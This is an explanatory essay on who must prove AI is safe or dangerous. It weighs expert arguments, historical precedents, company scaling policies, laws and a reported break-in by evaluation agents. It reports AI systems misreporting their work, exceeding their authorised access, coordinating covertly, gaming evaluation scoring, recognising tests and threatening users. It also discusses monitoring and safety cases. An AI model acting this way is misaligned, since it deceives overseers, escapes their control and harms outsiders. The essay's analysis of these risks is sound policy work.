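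This default is plausible for harms that depend on wide adoption. It is less reassuring about harms that could start in one laboratory or with one malicious user. Slow adoption also helps only if someone is checking for harm, and almost nobody outside the industry was doing that with leaded gasoline.

Kapoor and colleagues have a partial answer, because they plan to look for evidence themselves. They are testing whether AI agents can carry out open-ended research, partly to get early warning of AI that improves itself. In the first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. If reviewers began to accept such papers, that would be evidence against the group's default, so their position is easier to test than Andreessen's.

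### Presuming that it is dangerous to build

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the best-known case for presuming danger in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training instead of writing out their behaviour, so they cannot choose precisely what the systems will pursue. A superhuman system with slightly wrong goals would have no reason to leave people the resources they need. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they conclude that losing control is "the default outcome" of building superhuman AI.

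"Default" here means what will happen unless somebody prevents it, so it is a forecast rather than a default hypothesis. Yudkowsky and Soares make this forecast confidently, which gives them a heavy burden of proof. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book offers vague theory, parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. These critics are defending their own work, which they say others accuse of endangering the world. A review in Lawfare also calls the book's central thesis unproven, saying it leaves open how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system.

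These objections count heavily against the forecast but much less against a presumption of danger. Someone who wants AI companies to carry the burden of proof only has to point out that the companies cannot answer the three questions either.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, relies on this weaker claim. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he wrote that nobody knew how to make sure that an AI at least as capable as people would behave as its developers intended. He wants "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about" because the stakes are so high.

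He also describes how an AI system could go wrong. Developers give it a goal and a set of safety rules in ordinary language. If the goal is hard to reach within the rules, the system searches for ways to reach the goal and obey the rules, and may find a reading that satisfies their wording but defeats their purpose, as a company's tax lawyers might. A system can also reach many goals more easily if it stays switched on and gains more control over its surroundings. Bengio wrote that researchers had already seen signs of such tendencies. Researchers can test parts of this account on existing systems, which partly answers Andreessen.

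Critics sometimes compare worrying about AI to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss justifies acting on even the tiniest probability. Bengio replies that the probabilities are not tiny for AI. In a late 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause harm on the scale of human extinction. Bengio admits that this estimate is only informed intuition and not enough by itself to decide policy.

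But Bengio doesn't say what evidence would be strong enough to end the presumption of danger, and neither did the biologists at Asilomar in 1975.

### How would people survive?

Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, try to shift the burden of proof by changing the question. Stories about how AI might kill everyone sound speculative, so sceptics find them easy to criticise. The philosophers ask the sceptics to explain how humanity survives instead, and find four main possibilities:

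- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that lead it to leave people alone.
- People reliably detect and disable any AI that wants to destroy them.

Each of these ways to avoid catastrophe faces a difficulty. Heavy investment and steady progress make a scientific barrier to more capable AI less likely. A ban needs worldwide agreement, but each country would gain by breaking it. An AI's goals may conflict with people's because both require the same resources. Detecting and disabling dangerous AI relies on fallible people and off switches, and it has to keep working as AI becomes more capable.

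Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so the chance of destruction is the four chances of failure multiplied together, each estimated assuming the earlier stories have failed. The table below shows the results if every story has the same chance of success. The first, second and fourth rows come from the paper, and the same formula gives the others.

| Chance that each story succeeds | Chance of destruction |
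|---|---|
| 10% | 66% |
| 50% | 6.25% |
| 68% | 1% |
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 97% | About 1 in a million |

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence to rule out a significant risk. That depends on what counts as significant. Giving each story a 68% chance, which is not an extreme view, brings the risk down to 1%. American regulators often act when the risk to a single person reaches one in a million, and an optimist would have to be almost certain of each story in turn to bring the risk down to that level.

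The answer also depends on how the philosophers divide up the future. Adding a fifth safeguard with a 50% chance of working would lower the risk from 6.25% to about 3%. They also consider a period of a few thousand years, over which even a small yearly risk becomes large. A 0.1% chance of disaster each year adds up to 63% over a thousand years. They also count a future in which people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices as destruction. Their figures therefore cannot be compared directly with estimates of extinction this century.

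It is reasonable to ask for a survival story. Physicists at CERN eventually produced a good one for their collider, supported by the fact that astronomers can still see old stars. Nobody has evidence that strong for any of the four AI survival stories.

### Does uncertainty favour either side?

In his widely read essay *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) recommended "radical agnosticism". He wrote that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, so nobody can foresee the effects of AI. He argued that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely, and that "we should take the plunge".

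In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander accused Cowen of what he called the safe uncertainty fallacy, which is to argue that everything will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would find it reassuring not to know what the ship was going to do. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which was to kill everybody, would not make the risk 1%, because the items are not equally likely and a more inventive person could halve the figure by making the list twice as long.

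Past cases don't settle the question either, because people can choose different ones. Alexander says a sceptic might count about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, none of which killed everyone. A pessimist might count about a dozen times that a more intelligent human species appeared, after which the older species always disappeared. Both records are weak evidence. Even if AI resembles the earlier inventions, a hundred without an extinction rule out only an extinction risk above about 3% per invention, by the rule of three. Some of the older species probably evolved into the newer ones instead of being wiped out.

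Alexander also criticizes assuming there is no danger until someone proves it. He recalls that early in 2020, some doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, although nobody had yet studied the question. One reader of Astral Codex Ten called this way of arguing "null hypothesis football".

Cowen's defenders can fairly reply that uncertainty alone does not support alarm either. Alexander writes that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability. Under that rule, a person who knew nothing about AI would have to give extinction, a golden age and very little change a 50% probability each, which adds up to an impossible 150%. Alexander's own estimate of a 33% chance of extinction therefore has to rest on specific arguments about AI, as he says it does.

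The starship example leaves out Cowen's argument that the world is about to become less stable whatever happens with AI, so restricting AI would not keep things as they are. If America stopped, China might build the technology instead. In the podcast description he posted as *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen adds that people worried about AI are too willing to give up freedom to reduce a risk that is far from certain. These are reasons to compare the dangers of restricting AI with those of not restricting it, but they require the kind of forecasting that he says nobody can do.

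Langosco (2023), in *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, offers a more useful way to think about it. In what he calls a default-success scenario, accidents are rare. Modern aviation is an example, since a crash usually takes several independent failures. In a default-failure scenario, accidents are normal. The difference can matter more than how uncertain people are. Suppose there are four unknown conditions, each with an independent 50% chance of turning out well:

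- If disaster happens only when all four turn out badly, its chance is 6.25%.
- If people are safe only when all four turn out well, the chance of disaster is 93.75%.

Someone equally ignorant about every condition for survival would be fairly calm if any one of them were enough, and close to despair if all of them were required. The survival stories follow the first, more hopeful pattern. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect argue for the second, since they think a superhuman AI would be dangerous unless its makers got several difficult things right. People need evidence about which pattern AI follows to defend either default.

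### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

Politicians and investors have argued over similar questions in different terms. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models, saying that policy "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that such models would cause mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's firm, wrote that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. A commentary in Fortune (2024) likewise called for investing aggressively in AI, and not encumbering it, until people understood that risk.

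In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compare these demands with the tactics that delayed action on tobacco and fossil fuels. They print three similar-sounding quotations without labels and invite readers to guess the subject of each. The quotations come from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the 2024 letter to Newsom.

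But similar wording does not show that the people asking for evidence about AI are wrong. Specialists in gut bacteria also asked for more evidence about recombinant DNA, and they were right. The tobacco comparison is also weak because by 1965 researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer in large studies of people who had already fallen ill, and nobody has comparable data on an AI catastrophe.

Casper and colleagues make a better argument, which is that evidence of danger can go unpublished or unrecorded. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report that others could learn from. Lawyers advise engineers not to write down possible dangers, since an opponent could use the document in court. A run of successes can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew safely nine times before it broke apart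 in 1986, but nine safe flights rule out only a failure rate above about 28% with 95% confidence.

Companies that regulation would affect also produce much of the research. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article led by Rishi Bommasani, argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. According to Casper and colleagues, five of its seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to companies. The five included a vice president at Meta and several founders of AI firms. These ties do not refute the article, but it should have disclosed them.

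Casper and colleagues respond by distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. A lack of evidence may be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules that produce more evidence. They list fifteen measures, including a register of the most advanced systems, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Such rules would keep the default assumption of safety but require companies to provide evidence that could overturn it.

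Their opponents worry about rules based on guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* that estimating the risk from AI as capable as people is "not meaningful", because there are no past cases to check the estimates against. They warned policymakers not to act on such numbers. Tokson (2024) answers that a government can be justified in regulating a danger it cannot quantify. He imagines an agency's scientists reporting that a new technology will probably be remarkably dangerous, although they cannot say how dangerous. The decision is easier in his example than it is for AI, since the median AI researcher in the survey Bengio cites thought extinction-level harm unlikely.

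A more practical objection is that some proposed laws use a poor proxy for risk. They would apply to any system trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous the system is. Casper and colleagues accept this objection for bans but not for paperwork, because registering a harmless system costs little. Their argument is convincing for a simple register but less so for all fifteen measures together, since large companies can afford independent assessments more easily than small ones can.

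Asking for evidence of marginal risk is sensible when AI only repeats information that people could have found with a search engine. But it can set an impossible standard, as Judge Wilkey's demand did for lead from exhaust. For example, investigators may be unable to determine how much AI contributed to a successful cyberattack.

The two camps agree more than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors also called for a register, testing, monitoring and incident reports, though they did not say what regulators should do. Two years later he joined Kapoor and Narayanan in founding a laboratory to measure AI's progress and effects. Bengio wants much more research on the risks, and even Cowen has paid for some work on making AI do what people intend. The camps still disagree about whether the law should require companies to produce the evidence, and about what companies may do until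 it arrives.

### What can the older cases say about AI?

Each of the four historical disputes resembles the one over AI in an important way and differs from it in another:

| Case | A feature AI shares | A feature AI lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | Companies hold much of the evidence about their own product | A known poison that doctors can measure in the blood |
| CFC sprays | A forecast of serious harm before anyone has measured it | A cheap substitute for most uses |
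| Recombinant DNA | Leading researchers raised the alarm themselves | A small field that could pause at little cost |
| Particle colliders | The feared harm includes the end of humanity | A natural record of similar events |

The history of leaded gasoline is a reason to require AI companies to disclose what they know, because outsiders could not correct the industry's account for forty years. It is weaker evidence of how dangerous AI is. Both sides in 1925 agreed that enough lead would poison people and argued only about the dose, whereas people still disagree about whether superhuman AI would be harmful at all.

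The CFC case shows that governments can act sensibly on a forecast. But chemists had described a specific mechanism and could test each reaction separately, while Bengio's account of how an AI might escape control has few steps that anyone can measure as precisely. CFC sprays also had substitutes, such as roll-on deodorant. Narrower AI systems could replace a general one for some tasks, but a company that wants a machine able to do any intellectual work has no substitute.

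In a passage quoted by readers of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says that a world where people invent "gasoline and refrigerants and medication", and sometimes cause harm, is much better than one where they never try. He makes an exception for AI because humanity could recover from leaded gasoline but might not from a hostile superintelligence.

Asilomar is the most popular comparison. Katja Grace, who led the survey that Bengio cites, wrote a case study of the conference for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2015, on what it could teach people trying to reduce the risks from AI. In both cases, researchers worried about a new technology before it had hurt anyone. But the biologists of 1974 already had the bacteria they were worried about and could soon test whether the weak laboratory strain survived in the gut. In 2015, people worried about superhuman AI were preparing for machines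 that did not exist.

The biologists could also make a pause work because a few hundred people used the technique and most depended on public grants. In March 2023 thousands of people, including Bengio, signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. No leading laboratory announced a pause. By then several companies were competing for a very large market, and none could be sure that its rivals would stop.

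Critics of Asilomar such as Benjamin Hurlbut object that it let scientists choose which risks count, and they would not want AI researchers to copy it even if that were possible. Their objection may apply even more strongly to AI. Casper and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019, which found that researchers mostly valued how well systems performed and seldom mentioned users' rights or ethical principles.

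Of the four cases, only the colliders raised fears of a harm as large as the one Yudkowsky and Soares predict. Physicists could cite billions of years of cosmic rays as evidence of safety, while the closest thing AI has to a natural record is Alexander's list of extinct human species. Without a record like the physicists', a safety argument for superhuman AI would have to rest on theory and tests of weaker systems, and the people best placed to make it would mostly work for the companies building the AI.

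## Who must prove what under AI laws and company safety rules?

As of December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union requires a company to get a regulator's approval before it releases a general-purpose AI model. The leading companies' own rules require them to produce evidence of safety, but the companies also choose the tests, judge the results and can change the rules.

### Safeguards first, answers later

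In May 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used before, called ASL-3, without having determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic worried that the model might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force that month allowed a release without these safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company had to add them if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below one.

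The default assumption was that a new model was dangerous enough to need the safeguards. The company had to show otherwise, to a standard of proof that had no numerical threshold. Until it did, the rule was to release the model with the safeguards on.

Under a rule that someone must first show danger, Anthropic would not have added the safeguards. Suppose testers estimate a 30% chance that a model has crossed the threshold. A company that must get the chance below 5% would add safeguards even if a company that waits until a crossing is more likely than not would leave them out. The two rules lead to different decisions whenever the estimate is between 5% and 50%, and Anthropic's testers were somewhere in that range.

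The precaution was a fairly small burden for Anthropic, much smaller than delaying the release until the tests were conclusive would have been. Automatic filters checked users' questions and the model's answers, and blocked a narrow class of weapons-related material. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. The filters needed extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic could remove the safeguards if later tests were reassuring, and it had already decided that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them.

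### What counts as crossing a threshold?

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026, and the July version has two weapons thresholds. The lower one covers models that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons and use them. The higher one covers models that could do the work of the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons. At either threshold, a developer "should make a strong argument" that its model will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely.

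One of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry would put the burden of proof on the developer, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations alone. At the lower threshold, it firmly plans to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, which it expects will meet the recommended standard but does not guarantee. Anthropic's reason for not committing alone is that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful will set the pace. DuPont had a similar reason in 1986 for preferring global limits on CFCs to American ones. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also proposed shared safety standards.

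The change angered some people who had taken the old policy as a promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic had broken commitments that many people relied on when making important decisions. The employee who led the rewrite conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have gotten the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause under some conditions, and that the company was responsible for this. GovAI, in an outside assessment titled *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, judged it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow in practice. That is true, but it also means that a company can drop a burden of proof it placed on itself once it finds the burden too heavy.

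Anthropic applied the new thresholds in September 2026. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, it judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. It gave the public version, Claude Fable 5.1, the same biology safeguards as the previous model. In 2025 Anthropic had added safeguards because it could not rule out the lower threshold, and it said it had ruled out the need for anything stronger. In 2026 it left the safeguards unchanged despite its uncertainty about the higher threshold. The standard for deciding that a model is safe enough therefore seems to have dropped, though the practical difference may be small because Anthropic's plan for the higher threshold is mainly to extend the same protections to more uses.

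Outsiders would find it hard to check such a judgment, as the case of the next model, Mythos 5.2, shows. In one exercise, expert teams used the model to plan a project with viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier Claude model, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had not reached the higher threshold, then asked what result would have meant that it had. Anthropic had named no number in advance, so the exercise could make people more or less worried, but the model could not clearly fail it. The biologists at Asilomar and the collider laboratories had not named such a number either.

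Anthropic has also corrected for false alarms. In August 2026 it cut the number of biology requests that Claude Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, while still barring risky subjects such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Approved organisations can apply to use the same underlying model with fewer restrictions (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). This tiered access resembles the containment levels biologists adopted in 1975. It also puts part of the burden of proof on users, who must show a good reason for wanting the less restricted version.

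### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model gave misleading accounts of what it had and had not done, and that it used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its task without asking permission (summarised in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

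For this release at least, OpenAI treated its own bad test results as enough reason to stop. Nobody outside the company had shown that the model would hurt anyone, and no regulator had asked for a delay.

The standard of proof is harder to identify. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. Comparing a model with the previous one is easy and shows whether the new one is worse. But suppose every new model misleads its users in 1% of tasks, the same rate as its predecessor, while people give it ten times as many tasks and more important ones. Each model would pass the comparison, and the number of serious deceptions would still multiply.

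OpenAI treats dangerous abilities differently from bad behaviour. Earlier in September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released it, with stronger safeguards, whereas failures in GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour stopped that model's release.

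### Who can say no?

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, but it also runs the business and so has an interest in releasing the model. A board committee oversees leadership's decisions.

Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body at Anthropic, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. GovAI welcomed the reports but noted that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a pilot in which four outside organisations, including the evaluator METR, work on site to check its models, safeguards and monitoring. The pilot has rules on conflicts of interest,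 disputes and publication.

These arrangements are better than those for leaded gasoline, where the industry paid for nearly all the research. Outside reviewers with access can find errors that a company would miss or prefer to overlook. But a critical review stops a release only if the company's leaders decide to act on it or fear the consequences of ignoring it.

### Can anyone make a convincing safety case?

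A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Other industries have used them for decades. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required operators to submit one for each offshore installation. The operator starts with a main claim, such as "this platform is acceptably safe to operate", divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each.

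Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much of this structure. One part addresses the danger that Anthropic's own models might secretly work against the company or the public. Anthropic argues for eight claims, including these:

- The models probably cannot do much harm without anyone noticing.
- Severe hidden misalignment, meaning that a model generally pursues harmful goals in secret, is very unlikely.
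- If some kinds of misalignment do exist, Anthropic's monitoring and other controls will probably prevent a catastrophe.
- Anthropic has considered the right threats.

This layered argument is like the one Giddings and Mangano made for the Large Hadron Collider, but its evidence is less reliable. They used observations of white dwarfs, which are not affected by being observed, whereas an AI model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its own report, along with the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than it believes.

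Recognising tests matters so much because it can defeat several pieces of evidence at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is secretly misaligned, and that such a model would pass any one of three tests 30% of the time, while a well-behaved model always passes. If the tests are independent and the model passes all three, the chance of misalignment is

(0.10 × 0.30³) ÷ (0.10 × 0.30³ + 0.90) ≈ 0.003

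or 0.3%. But if a model that can fool one test can fool them all, the three passes are worth only one:

(0.10 × 0.30) ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90) ≈ 0.032

The remaining risk is about ten times as high, and the list of passed tests looks the same in both cases.

A sceptic can fairly object that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a very capable AI system. Anthropic partly agrees. It admits in its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail, ahead of time, which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which precautions will be enough, and that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good assessment. It also expects that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind their own risk assessments. Reviewers would then have to consider whether the systems had manipulated the evidence.

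The objection is much weaker for less capable models. A developer can argue that a model is safe because it cannot cause the harm in question, as biologists argued that the K-12 strain of *E. coli* was too feeble to cause an epidemic. Anthropic expects early safety cases to rely heavily on such limits. The argument stops working as models improve, and developers then have to show that a model able to do harm will not do it. A law that required a convincing case at that stage would amount to a ban until somebody worked out how to make such a case.

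### One trial, two readings

A randomised trial of AI help in biology shows how much the default assumption can change how people read a result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to learn five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

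The main test was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the last column below, a ratio of 1 means AI made no difference.

| Outcome | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 people (5.2%) | 5 people (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
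| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (*P* = 0.059) |
| Estimate for a typical task, from all the data | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

Someone who presumes AI is safe can say the trial found no significant difference, and slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without it. Participants also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Someone who presumes danger can say the results are compatible with AI making success 2.6 times as likely. Both readings are accurate because the intervals include both no effect and a large one.

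The standard of proof matters too. Hong and colleagues estimated an 85.5% probability that AI gives at least some help with a typical task. That estimate would be enough if a regulator only had to show that AI was more likely than not to help, but not if the regulator had to show a statistically significant increase in completed work. Hong and colleagues made the estimate after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis. But the people with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

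The trial had too little statistical power to be very reassuring. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but both were far lower. They calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A biologist who had thought there was a 30% chance that AI doubles the odds should still put it at about 22% after this result. If the biologist had given a tripling a 30% chance, that should fall to about 11%.

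Ruling out a doubling would have taken about 230 people in each group, three times as many as took part, assuming a success rate of 6.6% in both groups. With fewer people, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates would still include 2. Regulators who want companies to rule out danger should therefore state how large an effect they must rule out, because the required study size depends on it.

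Even a perfect trial of mid-2025 models would be weak evidence about the models of December 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case, since newer models are better and people are learning to use them well. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which make the real task harder. By September 2026, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

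### What the laws ask for

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to making developers prove safety. For "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, a provider must assess its system before selling it, and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". But a 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Until then, providers can keep selling these systems without meeting those duties.

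The act contains a true default for general-purpose models. Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". Its developer can avoid the stricter duties to test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents only by presenting "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model poses no systemic risk. The developer can sell the model without waiting for permission. The European Commission can later order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but the Commission must justify the order.

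California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. To win, the state has to prove that a company broke its own published rules or made misleading statements, which is easier than proving that a model is dangerous. But the state has less to enforce if a company's framework promises little. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet such laws, and notes in it that the company's other internal practices may go further than the law requires.

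New York nearly adopted a stronger rule. In June 2025 its legislature voted to bar developers from releasing a model that "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The ban was dropped in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, and the final law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is much closer to California's.

One bill before Congress, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a federal testing programme before releasing them. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates called the bill weaker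 than the main one before Congress. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording of that provision was not precise enough and would be rewritten.

| Rule | Default for a new model | Who must prove what | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 policy | Needs stronger safeguards | The company, that the model is far below the threshold | Release with safeguards |
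| EU AI Act, largest models | Has high-impact capabilities | The developer, that it poses no systemic risk | Release, with testing and reporting |
| California | May go on sale | The state, that a company broke its own rules or misled people | Release, with a published framework |
| New York's dropped ban | May go on sale | The state, that the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Release unless the risk is unreasonable |
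| Anthropic's draft bill | May go on sale | The government, that catastrophe is imminent | Release |

A government that had to show imminent catastrophe could not have restricted CFCs in 1977, when the forecast harm was decades away, or lead, which builds up in the body over years. High standards are normal for emergency court orders, and the draft bill might be reasonable if other laws dealt with slower dangers. But it fits poorly with Anthropic's own policy, which recommends that independent third parties decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. That policy would put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas the draft bill would put it on the government.

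### Does international law already put the burden on developers?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that countries are already legally obliged to act on the risk of human extinction from AI. They regard the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law and combine it with the right to life, which requires governments to protect people from serious threats as well as to refrain from killing them. Because extinction would be irreversible, they conclude that scientific uncertainty cannot excuse a failure to regulate.

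If Druzin and colleagues are right, the duty falls on governments, which could meet it in several ways. They could make developers prove safety, or they could set up an agency to look for danger, as the United States did for fuel additives in 1970. In a 2010 dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach might help to interpret their treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate what the precautionary principle requires. Their argument gives governments a reason to pass laws, but it would be hard to sue a company on that basis.

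### After the Hugging Face break-in

Until the summer of 2026, companies could answer most warnings about AI systems escaping control by pointing out that this had happened only in artificial tests. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

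The break-in refuted the assumption that isolated computing environments were enough to contain very capable models, though it was far from a catastrophe. OpenAI now accepts this, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools. Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

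A defender of the old default could still argue that this accident happened during testing and is weak evidence about the products people use. The companies selling leaded gasoline similarly distinguished dangers in the factory from dangers on the street. The distinction has some merit now, as it did in 1925, because a cybersecurity test encourages agents to break into systems, and ordinary users get a model with more safeguards. But it is weaker for AI than it was for gasoline, because companies sell much the same agents that they test, and this accident affected an outsider.

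After the incident, OpenAI built a new test to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, an older model without its usual safeguards did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. This is a large improvement, but how much the 0% shows depends on how many times OpenAI ran the test. If it ran the test 300 times, the rule of three leaves a true rate of up to 1%, or 12 of 1,200 agents. Good results also may not carry over to the next version. OpenAI shelved GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it exceeded its authority.

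On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The state still has to prove its case, so the default has not changed. In an American civil suit, that normally means showing only that its account is more likely than not to be true, and a past break-in is much easier to prove than a future catastrophe. Judge Wilkey would have approved of this kind of evidence, because he thought only past harm was convincing proof of danger.

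The lawsuit could matter more for what it reveals than for any penalty. A court can order a company to hand over internal documents, which might show what OpenAI knew about its agents before July. California's reporting rules are less useful here, because they count a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The break-in also makes it harder for any developer to claim surprise next time, since a court deciding whether an accident was foreseeable can compare it with this one. None of this requires a company to show that its next model is safe. If the state wins, careless testing will become more expensive, and companies will have a stronger reason to look for problems before a release, or to avoid writing down what they find.
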